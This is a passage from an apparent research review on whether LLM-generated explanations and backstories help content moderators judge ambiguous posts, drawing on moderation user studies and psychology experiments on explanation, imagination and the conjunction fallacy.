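Zhang and colleagues kept only hard posts whose label they agreed on, so their experiment measures how well people recognise a single correct reading. Generated contexts are meant for posts with several readings. In the example, the remark about the heavy load is ordinary concern if the person has just had back surgery, but no worker saw an explanation that gave such a context.

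In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) showed people reasons for both labels, hateful and not hateful, and, separately, a generated context. They used 100 tweets, half of which most annotators had labelled hateful. GPT-3 explained both labels for every tweet, once directly and once after an instruction to think step by step, which made the explanations longer. The prompt for the context was "What is the context of the tweet?", which did not mention a label.

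2,400 crowd workers rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), and three people rated each tweet with each kind of text. The table gives the average ratings.

| What people saw with the tweet | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |
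| Why it is hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Why it is not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context | 2.82 | 4.05 |

The researchers worry most that a fluent explanation can make harmless content look hateful, and the direct explanations raised the average rating for non-hateful tweets from 3.16 to 3.64. One of these tweets suggested that someone "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the writer's own tweets. According to GPT-3's explanation, the tweet was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology. Two of the three people who read this explanation rated the tweet 4, compared with one of the three who saw no explanation.

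When people saw reasons for both labels, their average ratings stayed close to those given without an explanation. This fits the laboratory experiments, in which arguments for both sides reduced overreliance but did not make people more accurate.

Of all the conditions in these studies, the context condition comes closest to showing users a backstory, and its results are mildly encouraging. The average fell to 2.82 for non-hateful tweets and hardly changed for hateful ones. The gap between the two grew from 0.80 to 1.23 points, more than in any other condition, although part of the increase may be chance. But people rated the contexts as the least informative and least persuasive of the texts, and many contexts only summarised the tweet.

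The contexts could also contain guesses presented as facts. GPT-3 had only the text of the tweet about Nazis, but it wrote without qualification that the tweet referred to a recent controversy over Twitter's decision to ban certain users.

Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. This figure is hard to interpret because they counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority label from people who saw an explanation differed from the label given by three other people who didn't. The new label could therefore match the original annotators' and still count as an error. Two groups of three would also disagree about some tweets by chance, particularly since the original annotators had been divided over half of them. Comparing two groups without explanations would have shown how often this happens. The change in average ratings is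 better evidence that explanations influence people.

The step-by-step explanations for both labels led to fewer changed labels than the shorter pairs. But they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. The reasons for the hateful label came first, so these readers may have seen only one side. If a display includes a backstory for the opposite label, it should be visible without scrolling.

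A language model can also affect judgements without giving any reasons. In *HateBuffer* (2025), 80 people moderated hateful comments. Some saw modified versions, in which the system had hidden the target or a language model had paraphrased the offensive words, and could click to reveal the original. They rated the hate speech as less severe than people who saw the originals did, but they were no less tired or upset afterwards. Many still praised the system in interviews. A gentle backstory could also make a comment seem milder through its tone alone.

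*ComplLLM* (2026) describes an experiment with hints designed to help people catch errors in existing labels. Participants see a conversation between a person and a language model, along with the label that one demographic group gave the final response. Each hint consists of the name of a pattern in the response, such as "promotes violence", a short excerpt that participants can check against the response, and one sentence of explanation.

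### Working moderators and AI researchers

Professional moderators know their platform's policy far better than crowd workers do, so they may need explanations less. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) tested this with 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the general policy rule each post supposedly broke, and 800 with highlighted phrases. For "immigrants are parasites", the highlights would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

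The researchers took these explanations from human annotations, which they corrected, rather than from a language model, because the best model available got such explanations right only about half the time. To imitate an imperfect system, they presented harmless posts as violations in 10% of cases and paired real violations with wrong explanations in another 10%.

Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. The highlights saved 1.34 seconds (7.4%), while the policy rules saved no time. Neither affected accuracy significantly, even on harmless posts that came with an explanation for removing them. These moderators therefore seem to have resisted misleading explanations better than the crowd workers in the GPT-3 survey. Their training may be the reason, or applying a fixed policy may have been easier than rating hatefulness on a five-point scale.

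Nine of the 25 moderators worked significantly faster with the highlights, 13 showed no clear change, and three became slower. All three of these had started with the highlighted posts, so they may have needed time to get used to the material. Afterwards, 21 moderators preferred the highlights to the policy rules. Fifteen said they had used the highlights consistently, but only two said this of the rules. Twenty had looked at the rules only when in doubt, and three had ignored them.

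In *BIASX*, by contrast, explanations raised crowd workers' median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Highlights probably save time because they direct attention to words that the moderator has to read anyway. A backstory, like a policy rule, adds text to read, and it is usually longer than a rule. Moderators might ignore a backstory less often than a rule because it is about the particular post, but it is unlikely to make them faster.

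People's expectations of generated explanations can also be too high. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains its classifications. The participants then had an hour to rate generated explanations of why texts were or were not abusive, and answered the same questions again. Their scores fell by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness.

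Without a control group, the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of spending an hour reading abusive texts. With only 15 participants, the exact percentages are also unreliable. The explanations came from small, now outdated models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so the fall in trust may not occur with current ones.

The participants' comments are more useful for designers. When asked about the most common error, 27% named faulty logic, 20% named vagueness, and 13% each named cultural bias, invented facts and irrelevant information. Eleven of the 15 experts wanted explanations that agree with human reasoning (plausibility), while only three wanted explanations that agree with the model's reasoning (faithfulness).

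### Moderators judging comments from another culture

Foreign participants marked a Korean comment that called for rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive because of the words "root out". Korean annotators did not consider it offensive, because "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule, whom Koreans widely condemn. The foreign participants understood the translation but lacked this background.

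*LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that supplies this background. GPT-4o identifies the parts of a comment that depend on Korean knowledge, attitudes or internet culture, then searches the web and summarises what it finds, without judging the comment. Three GPT-4o moderators use this summary to label the comment, and the label is final if they all agree. Otherwise, three non-Korean people read the same summary and decide by majority vote.

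This system retrieves context from web pages rather than inventing it. A language model writes the summary, but someone can check its facts against the pages. An invented quarrel between neighbours would not have helped the foreign participants understand what "pro-Japanese collaborators" means. However, a web search usually cannot show whether the writer and the recipient of a message are old friends.

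Park and colleagues had three people judge 12 comments without the summaries and then judge the same comments with them. Accuracy rose from 22% to 61% (from 8 to 22 correct answers out of 36). This is a large improvement, but the sample is tiny and the participants had already seen the comments once. They could also answer "I don't know", which did not count as correct, so some of the improvement may come from people becoming willing to choose a label.

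On a larger set of 171 comments, the whole system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone, and people had to judge only 28 of them. Most of the improvement came from the models. On the 143 comments where the three GPT-4o moderators agreed, the system got about nine more right than GPT-4o alone. On the other 28, people were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o alone, a difference of about two comments. The paper's text gives 43% for GPT-4o on these 28, but this appears to be the score of one of the three GPT-4o moderators.

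Disagreement between the three GPT-4o moderators was a poor way to find difficult comments. GPT-4o alone correctly labeled 72% of the comments on which the moderators agreed and 67% of those on which they disagreed. Of the 143 unanimous labels, 31 were wrong, and the system did not send these comments to a person. A platform that showed contexts only when several copies of one model disagreed would leave many mistakes without context.

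### Readers of sexist remarks and political news

Other studies examine judgements that have no agreed answer. In *Just Like Me*, Ferguson, Aoyagui and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 people about eight examples of possible subtle sexism, including the single word "hysterical" and the use of "guys" for a mixed group. Each example came with an explanation of why it was or was not sexist. GPT-3 wrote four of the explanations, and four came from online discussions. Participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each explanation, and rated how relevant, convincing and trustworthy it was.

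*The Explanation That Hits Home* (2024) also has 20 participants and apparently draws on the same interviews. It describes subtle sexism as a setting in which explanations "can surface new interpretations". In one example, a person explained that "hysterical" derives from the Greek for "uterus" and that people rarely use it about men, which may give readers a reason for offence they had not considered. But the interviews examined how people perceive explanations, not how often they adopt a new interpretation.

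Without being asked, 19 of the 20 participants compared the explanations with their own opinions, and they tended to find explanations that matched their views and experiences more convincing and trustworthy. A backstory may therefore be least persuasive to readers who have overlooked the interpretation it supports.

Seventeen participants noticed signs of personal experience in the explanations. They often took these as evidence that a person had written the text and as a reason to trust it. One participant found such an experience convincing only if it had really happened. Backstories often have a first-person narrator who describes events that never took place, so readers may trust them as they would trust accounts of real experience.

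Interviews like these can show how people reason about an explanation. With only 20 participants and no correct answers to compare decisions against, they cannot establish how common a reaction is or whether the explanations improve decisions.

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affect a similarly subjective judgement. The researchers asked 124 crowd workers to judge whether short news excerpts leaned left, centre or right, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The workers then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence explanation or a detailed three-point one, and answered again. The researchers compared the answers with each publisher's usual leaning, which they treat as a convention, not the objective truth about an article.

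The workers' average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, by about the same amount whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's. Their accuracy, measured by agreement with the publisher's labels, was 47% both before and after. It rose from 68% to 76% when GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's and fell from 26% to 18% when it did not.

Their average agreement with one another also rose, from 0.18 to 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha. This is more likely because people moved towards the labels GPT-4o had suggested than because the explanations made the articles less ambiguous.

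Workers changed 20% of their labels after a detailed explanation and 8% after a brief one. This suggests that detail is persuasive, although GPT-4o's label also differed between the two versions for 8 of the 60 articles. No group reread the excerpt without help or saw GPT-4o's label without an explanation, so some of the increase in confidence may come from a second reading or from the label alone.

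Wang and colleagues recommend asking the model to include competing readings in its explanation, for example by adding "This could also be read as Center because..." They also suggest prompting it to give reasons an article might belong under each label, then identify the strongest evidence. They did not test either idea. Without the comparison of evidence, a plainly partisan article could seem ambiguous, which is the same reason backstories need weights. They also suggest linking each reason to a quotation from the article, which would make the reason easier to check.

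### Authors checking their own posts

*DeMod* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a ChatGPT-based tool that helps users of the Chinese social network Weibo before they publish a post. It marks toxic words in the draft, explains the problem and suggests a milder version. Users can also choose an audience, such as a parent, a friend or a stranger, and read a simulated conversation about the post. With the user's permission, the tool uses comments the chosen person has left on the user's earlier posts.

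Backstories change the situation, whereas these simulations change the reader, so they are better suited to showing reader disagreement.

Thirty-five people used the tool for a week. Thirty-three rated its toxicity detection as accurate, but only 16 said the same of its explanations. Several found the simulated reactions novel or helpful, and one said they were calming when the participant was angry. Another complained that the response did not sound like the friend it was meant to simulate, and some found the simulation too slow.

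The study had no comparison group, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the simulations predicted real reactions. Twenty-eight people who had taken part in interviews about the design also volunteered for the evaluation, so the participants were probably more interested in such a tool than most users. Authors are also better placed than moderators to judge the output and dismiss unrealistic reactions, because they know what they meant and often know the audience.

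### How many stories a moderator has time to read

The revised stories in the Emotional BackStories dataset average 79 words. A moderator reading 240 words a minute would need about 20 seconds for one story and about a minute for three. The Snapchat moderators spent 18 seconds on a whole post, so reading three stories as well would more than quadruple the time per post. A batch of 800 posts would take over 17 hours instead of four.

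Shorter contexts are more practical. "Old friends at a reunion", "Reply to a post about an ethnic group" and "Complaint about a losing team" contain 18 words in total and take less than five seconds to read. Reading them would still add about a quarter to the time per post. In *BIASX*, workers who saw only the name of the targeted group took about four seconds longer per post, although it was only one or two words long. They probably spent most of the extra time thinking, which may be worthwhile but adds to the time spent reading.

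Platforms could show contexts for only a small share of posts. If 5% of the 800 posts each came with three full stories, reading them would add 40 minutes to the four hours. Three short contexts on each of those posts would add three minutes.

Choosing the right 5% is difficult. Moderators could open the contexts when in doubt, as most of those at Snapchat did with the policy rules. However, a moderator may think a subtly toxic post is harmless and see no reason to look further. Selecting posts by the classifier's uncertainty instead would miss its confident mistakes.

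User appeals may be a better place to start. Moderators already review them, they are less numerous than flagged posts, and the post's author has given a reason to look again. The author can also explain what the post was about, although that account may be self-serving. If the thread does not settle the case, generated contexts could help the moderator decide what to ask the author.

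## Psychology experiments on how imagined explanations change belief

Suppose a moderator sees a 40% chance that "You people never change" is an attack on an ethnic group, then reads a backstory in which it is one and raises the estimate to 60%. A colleague who had seen the thread could justify such a change by explaining that the message answered a post about immigrants. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg study what listeners learn from such explanations in *Inference From Explanation*. Someone who hears "E because C" may learn that C and E both happened and that C caused E, and listeners can often infer much more.

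These inferences assume that the speaker knows the facts, and a language model given only the message does not know them. The moderator can still learn from its story of a possibility they had overlooked. But if they had already allowed for hostile replies, the story is no evidence of one, and the extra 20 points come from persuasion. Psychologists have studied such shifts since the 1970s, mostly by having people explain or imagine events they knew were hypothetical.

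### Explaining or imagining an outcome

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early experiment by Ross and colleagues. People read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely, even though they knew that the researchers had made it up.

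Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning, and also explaining the victory made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. This changed their predictions of whether the team would get a major bowl bid, but not their predictions of its season record.

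Hirt and Markman's first experiment shows how large the effect can be. They gave 307 students information about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including each one's answers to four test questions about whether they preferred risky or cautious actions. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the material showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. A control group did maths problems instead.

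All the students then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 for no relationship. The control group averaged 8.24. Students who had explained a positive relationship averaged 10.12, and those who had explained a negative one averaged 5.87. They had all read the same material, and what they explained had been assigned at random.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed studies of this kind and proposed a reason for the effect. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they frame the problem, evaluate the evidence and search for information, and they give viable alternatives less consideration. A backstory invites the same assumption, because it describes one situation as fact and ends with the message.

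Another account relies on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind. It implies that a story that is hard to picture could make an event seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a reprint of a 1985 article, link whether imagining a disease makes it seem more or less likely to how easily people can imagine it. They also describe how homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

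Telling people that a language model invented the situations may not prevent the effect. Participants in Ross and colleagues' experiment knew from the start that the event was hypothetical. In a 1980 study, Anderson and colleagues had people explain data about risk-taking and firefighting, then told them the data were fake. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that people continued to believe what they had explained.

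### Exceptions and failures

Repeatedly imagining an event can make it seem more plausible. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) asked 30 students to imagine future events, each involving a random combination of a person, a place and an object from their own lives. A day later, the students imagined half of the events once more and the other half four more times, then rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5. For negative events, the average rating was 2.27 after one repetition and 2.77 after four. For positive events, the averages were 2.47 and 2.81. The difference for neutral events was not significant. A moderator would normally read a backstory only once, but the same stock situations might recur many times in a shift.

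De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, found the reverse when people imagined alternatives to their own memories. One participant remembered missing a film because a friend's credit card had failed, and imagined that the card had worked. Thirty students rated the plausibility of such improved versions at 2.89 out of 5 after imagining them once and 2.59 after imagining them four times, even though the versions became more detailed and easier to imagine. Worse and neutral alternatives also became slightly less plausible.

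De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare the imagined version with what really happened, and that repetition draws attention to the differences. People cannot make this comparison for future events, and a moderator who has not opened the thread cannot make it either. Reading the thread first may give some protection against a generated story, because the moderator can then notice where the story differs from the thread.

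In most of these experiments, people produced the explanation themselves, whereas a display supplies it. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently shown that providing an explanation for an event increases confidence in it. Munnich and colleagues cite two examples. Wong found that research results seemed more obvious when an explanation came with them. Maguire and colleagues found that someone oversleeping on the day of an important meeting seemed less surprising to people who were told that a power cut had stopped the alarm than to people who had to think of a reason themselves.

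Munnich and colleagues found that explanations had hardly any effect on 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, who read about four studies, such as one on early television viewing and language delay. One group read the result with a ready-made explanation, a second read the result and explained it, and a third explained the result without knowing it was real. Everyone then explained a different result before rating how surprising the real one was and how likely it was to replicate. Only one of eight comparisons of the replication ratings showed a significant difference, with the highest ratings in the group that had explained a result they knew was real.

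Munnich and colleagues suspect that explaining a different result just before the ratings removed the bias. The third group is also a poor baseline, because explaining a possible result itself makes that result seem more likely. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that it is safe to show readers only one story.

### Details that make a story less probable

Every detail in a story is another thing that has to be true. The probability that both A and B are true is:

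P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last factor is at most 1, so the combination can never be more probable than A alone. People who judge it more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to representativeness, meaning that people judge probability by how well a description matches their picture of the person.

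The error was hard to remove. When the first option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the combination higher. When students chose which option to bet on for $10, 56% chose the combination. Among graduate students with several statistics courses, the rate fell to 36%. Doctors made the error too, even in medical cases. They ranked the possible symptoms of, for example, a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked a typical symptom together with an unusual one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

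Adding a cause to a predicted event can make it seem more probable, as in an experiment described in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional analysts, 115 people in all, to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension, and gave a higher figure. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, much as a backstory does for a message.

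The table applies the rule to a hostile backstory for "You people never change". The first probability is the weight of the hostile reply in the earlier example, and the others are invented.

| Detail added | Probability of the detail, given those above it | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| The message replied to a post about an ethnic group | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| The writer had quarrelled with a member of that group the same week | 0.3 | 0.12 |
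| A moderator had already warned the writer | 0.2 | 0.024 |

The full story has a probability of 2.4%, but many readers will find it more convincing than the first line alone. A display that put "40%" beside the full story would overstate its probability by a factor of almost 17. The 40% applies to every situation in which the message replied to such a post, so that figure belongs next to a short description of the group. An improbable story can still illustrate a probable reading, as long as readers do not assume the estimate includes the story's details.

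A moderator can also easily confuse the probability of the message given the story with the probability of the story given the message. A language model writes a backstory so that the message follows naturally from it, which makes the first probability high. The moderator needs the second, which also depends on how often such situations occur. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that this confusion cannot explain every case of the conjunction fallacy. For example, 72% of participants thought that the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set of a final but win the match than to lose the first set. Confusing the two probabilities cannot explain this answer, because it would make no sense to ask how probable it was that Borg reached the final, given the result of that final.

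Psychologists have long disputed how far the conjunction fallacy depends on the wording of the problem. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a 2021 replication with 1,032 people by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, found the fallacy for Linda but not for a second character, James. It found no sign that ambiguous wording explained the Linda result. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* records the outcome as mixed. The fallacy evidently occurs with only some descriptions, so a developer cannot assume that every added detail makes a backstory more convincing.

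Splitting a reading into several stories could cause the opposite error. In the "unlikelihood effect", people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate path to it. Three hostile situations with weights of 10%, 15% and 15% might therefore seem to add up to less than 40%. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low estimates. Showing the total for each label would be a simple precaution against this error.

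### Considering another outcome

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston tried to make people consider the opposite of what they believed, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. Both methods corrected biased judgements better than an instruction to be fair and unbiased, which, according to Hirt and Markman, did not reduce the bias at all. A story that supports another label is therefore likely to be more useful than a reminder to keep an open mind.

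Hirt and Markman tested whether the second explanation has to be for the opposite outcome. In the firefighter experiment, six further groups each explained two of the three possible relationships (positive, negative or none), one after the other. Whichever two they explained, their average ratings were between 8.24 and 8.93, close to the control group's 8.24. They were as confident in their answers as the other groups.

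In the second experiment, 548 students read about a coming match between two invented football teams. Explaining a convincing win by one team made students favour that team, but explaining both a convincing and a narrow win by the same team did not. If this applied to readers, two hostile backstories might bias them less than one. However, only the students who explained two results were reminded that the outcome was still open, which may partly explain the difference.

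The third experiment tested whether the alternative has to be plausible. During the 1993 baseball season, 115 fans read about the seven teams in one division. Most of them explained why the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some then explained why another team might. The table shows the average chance they gave the Expos.

| What participants explained | Chance of the Expos finishing first |
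|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then the Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then the Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then the Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that participants expected to finish last. Explaining a Marlins victory removed less than a fifth of the bias, while the other alternatives removed at least three quarters of it. People who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs also ranked the Phillies higher than people who had explained only an Expos win did, although they had not explained a Phillies win. Hirt and Markman conclude that an alternative prompts people to consider further possibilities only if it is plausible, and that otherwise they stay fixed on the first.

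The remedy returned people to what they would have believed without it, which was not necessarily correct. The control group gave the Expos a 46% chance and ranked the Phillies, who won the division, slightly higher. That seems to leave too little probability for the other five teams.

Asking people for more thoughts about an alternative outcome can make it seem less likely to them. Munnich and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanna and colleagues about a war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to list two thoughts about an alternative outcome considered it more likely, but people who had to list ten considered it less likely, apparently because ten were hard to think of. A reader given ready-made stories does not have to think of them, but a series of increasingly strained stories could have a similar effect.

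Taking another person's perspective can also make people less open to that person's view. *Questionable decisions* (Lewis, 2019) reproduces the abstract of three experiments by Catapano, Tormala and Rucker, with 2,734 people, in which this happened when participants generated arguments for an opposing view while taking the perspective of someone who held it. If a moderator rejects the writer's views, a first-person backstory might therefore work less well than a neutral description of the same situation.

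An alternative explanation can also be too persuasive. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about murder cases in which the defendant claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. They appeared to give this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. Similarly, a vivid, harmless explanation for a message might lead a moderator to excuse it even when it is very probably a threat.

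### Generated stories about the reader's own life

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, studied the effects of writing stories about one's own possible future with a language model. Participants answered questions about their circumstances. The system used their answers to write the opening of a story in which a policy risk had become reality, then suggested short continuations whenever they paused. One control group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

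The first experiment had 1,007 participants and was about cuts to science funding, which delayed a specialist's appointment by 14 months in the generated stories. The second had 894 participants and was about a cyberattack on satellites. The table shows the effect of the personal story in standard deviations. "Closeness" is how close the risk feels to one's own life.

| Outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
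|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy support, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means that a random participant from the personal-story group would feel closer to the risk than a random reader of the expert's story about 60% of the time. In the first experiment, the personal story's advantage over the expert's was larger for people who knew little about science funding (0.55) than for the others (0.16). People with unfavourable views of AI also showed the effect on closeness, so distrust of AI may offer little protection against it.

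The expert's story is a less exact comparison for science funding, because it was about a girl whom a new therapy had cured of cancer, not about delayed care. The researchers also measured policy support with different questions in the two experiments, which may explain part of the difference between the topics.

A risk can feel closer without seeming more probable, and people may reasonably support a policy once they understand what a disaster would mean for them. But the personal story was invented, and the participants helped write it. A backstory about a stranger's message is shorter and less personal, so it will probably have a weaker effect. It may also influence readers mainly through their feelings about the writer. Backstories for simulated quarrels changed readers' sympathy more than their judgement of the words.

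### One backstory or two

These experiments suggest that one backstory will bias a reader towards its label, and that two balanced backstories will bias the reader less. This is an inference from other kinds of task, but it fits the survey of tweets with GPT-3's explanations. Participants in that survey found harmless tweets more hateful when they saw reasons only for the hateful label, but not when they saw reasons for both labels.

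The stories are balanced only if both are plausible. "They are rehearsing a play" is an implausible backstory for "You are a waste of oxygen", and a reader who saw it after a hostile story would probably remain as convinced as before that the comment was hostile. The reunion story is more likely to work for "You people never change", because such reunions do happen. The stories should also have similar amounts of detail, since the longer one may otherwise seem more probable.

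Even well-matched stories could push readers towards 50–50, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the possibilities that a question lists. This tendency is called partition dependence. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication study, found it in several of the original scenarios but not consistently in others, and the effects were weaker. If the harmless reading has a weight of 95%, it may be better to show no stories.
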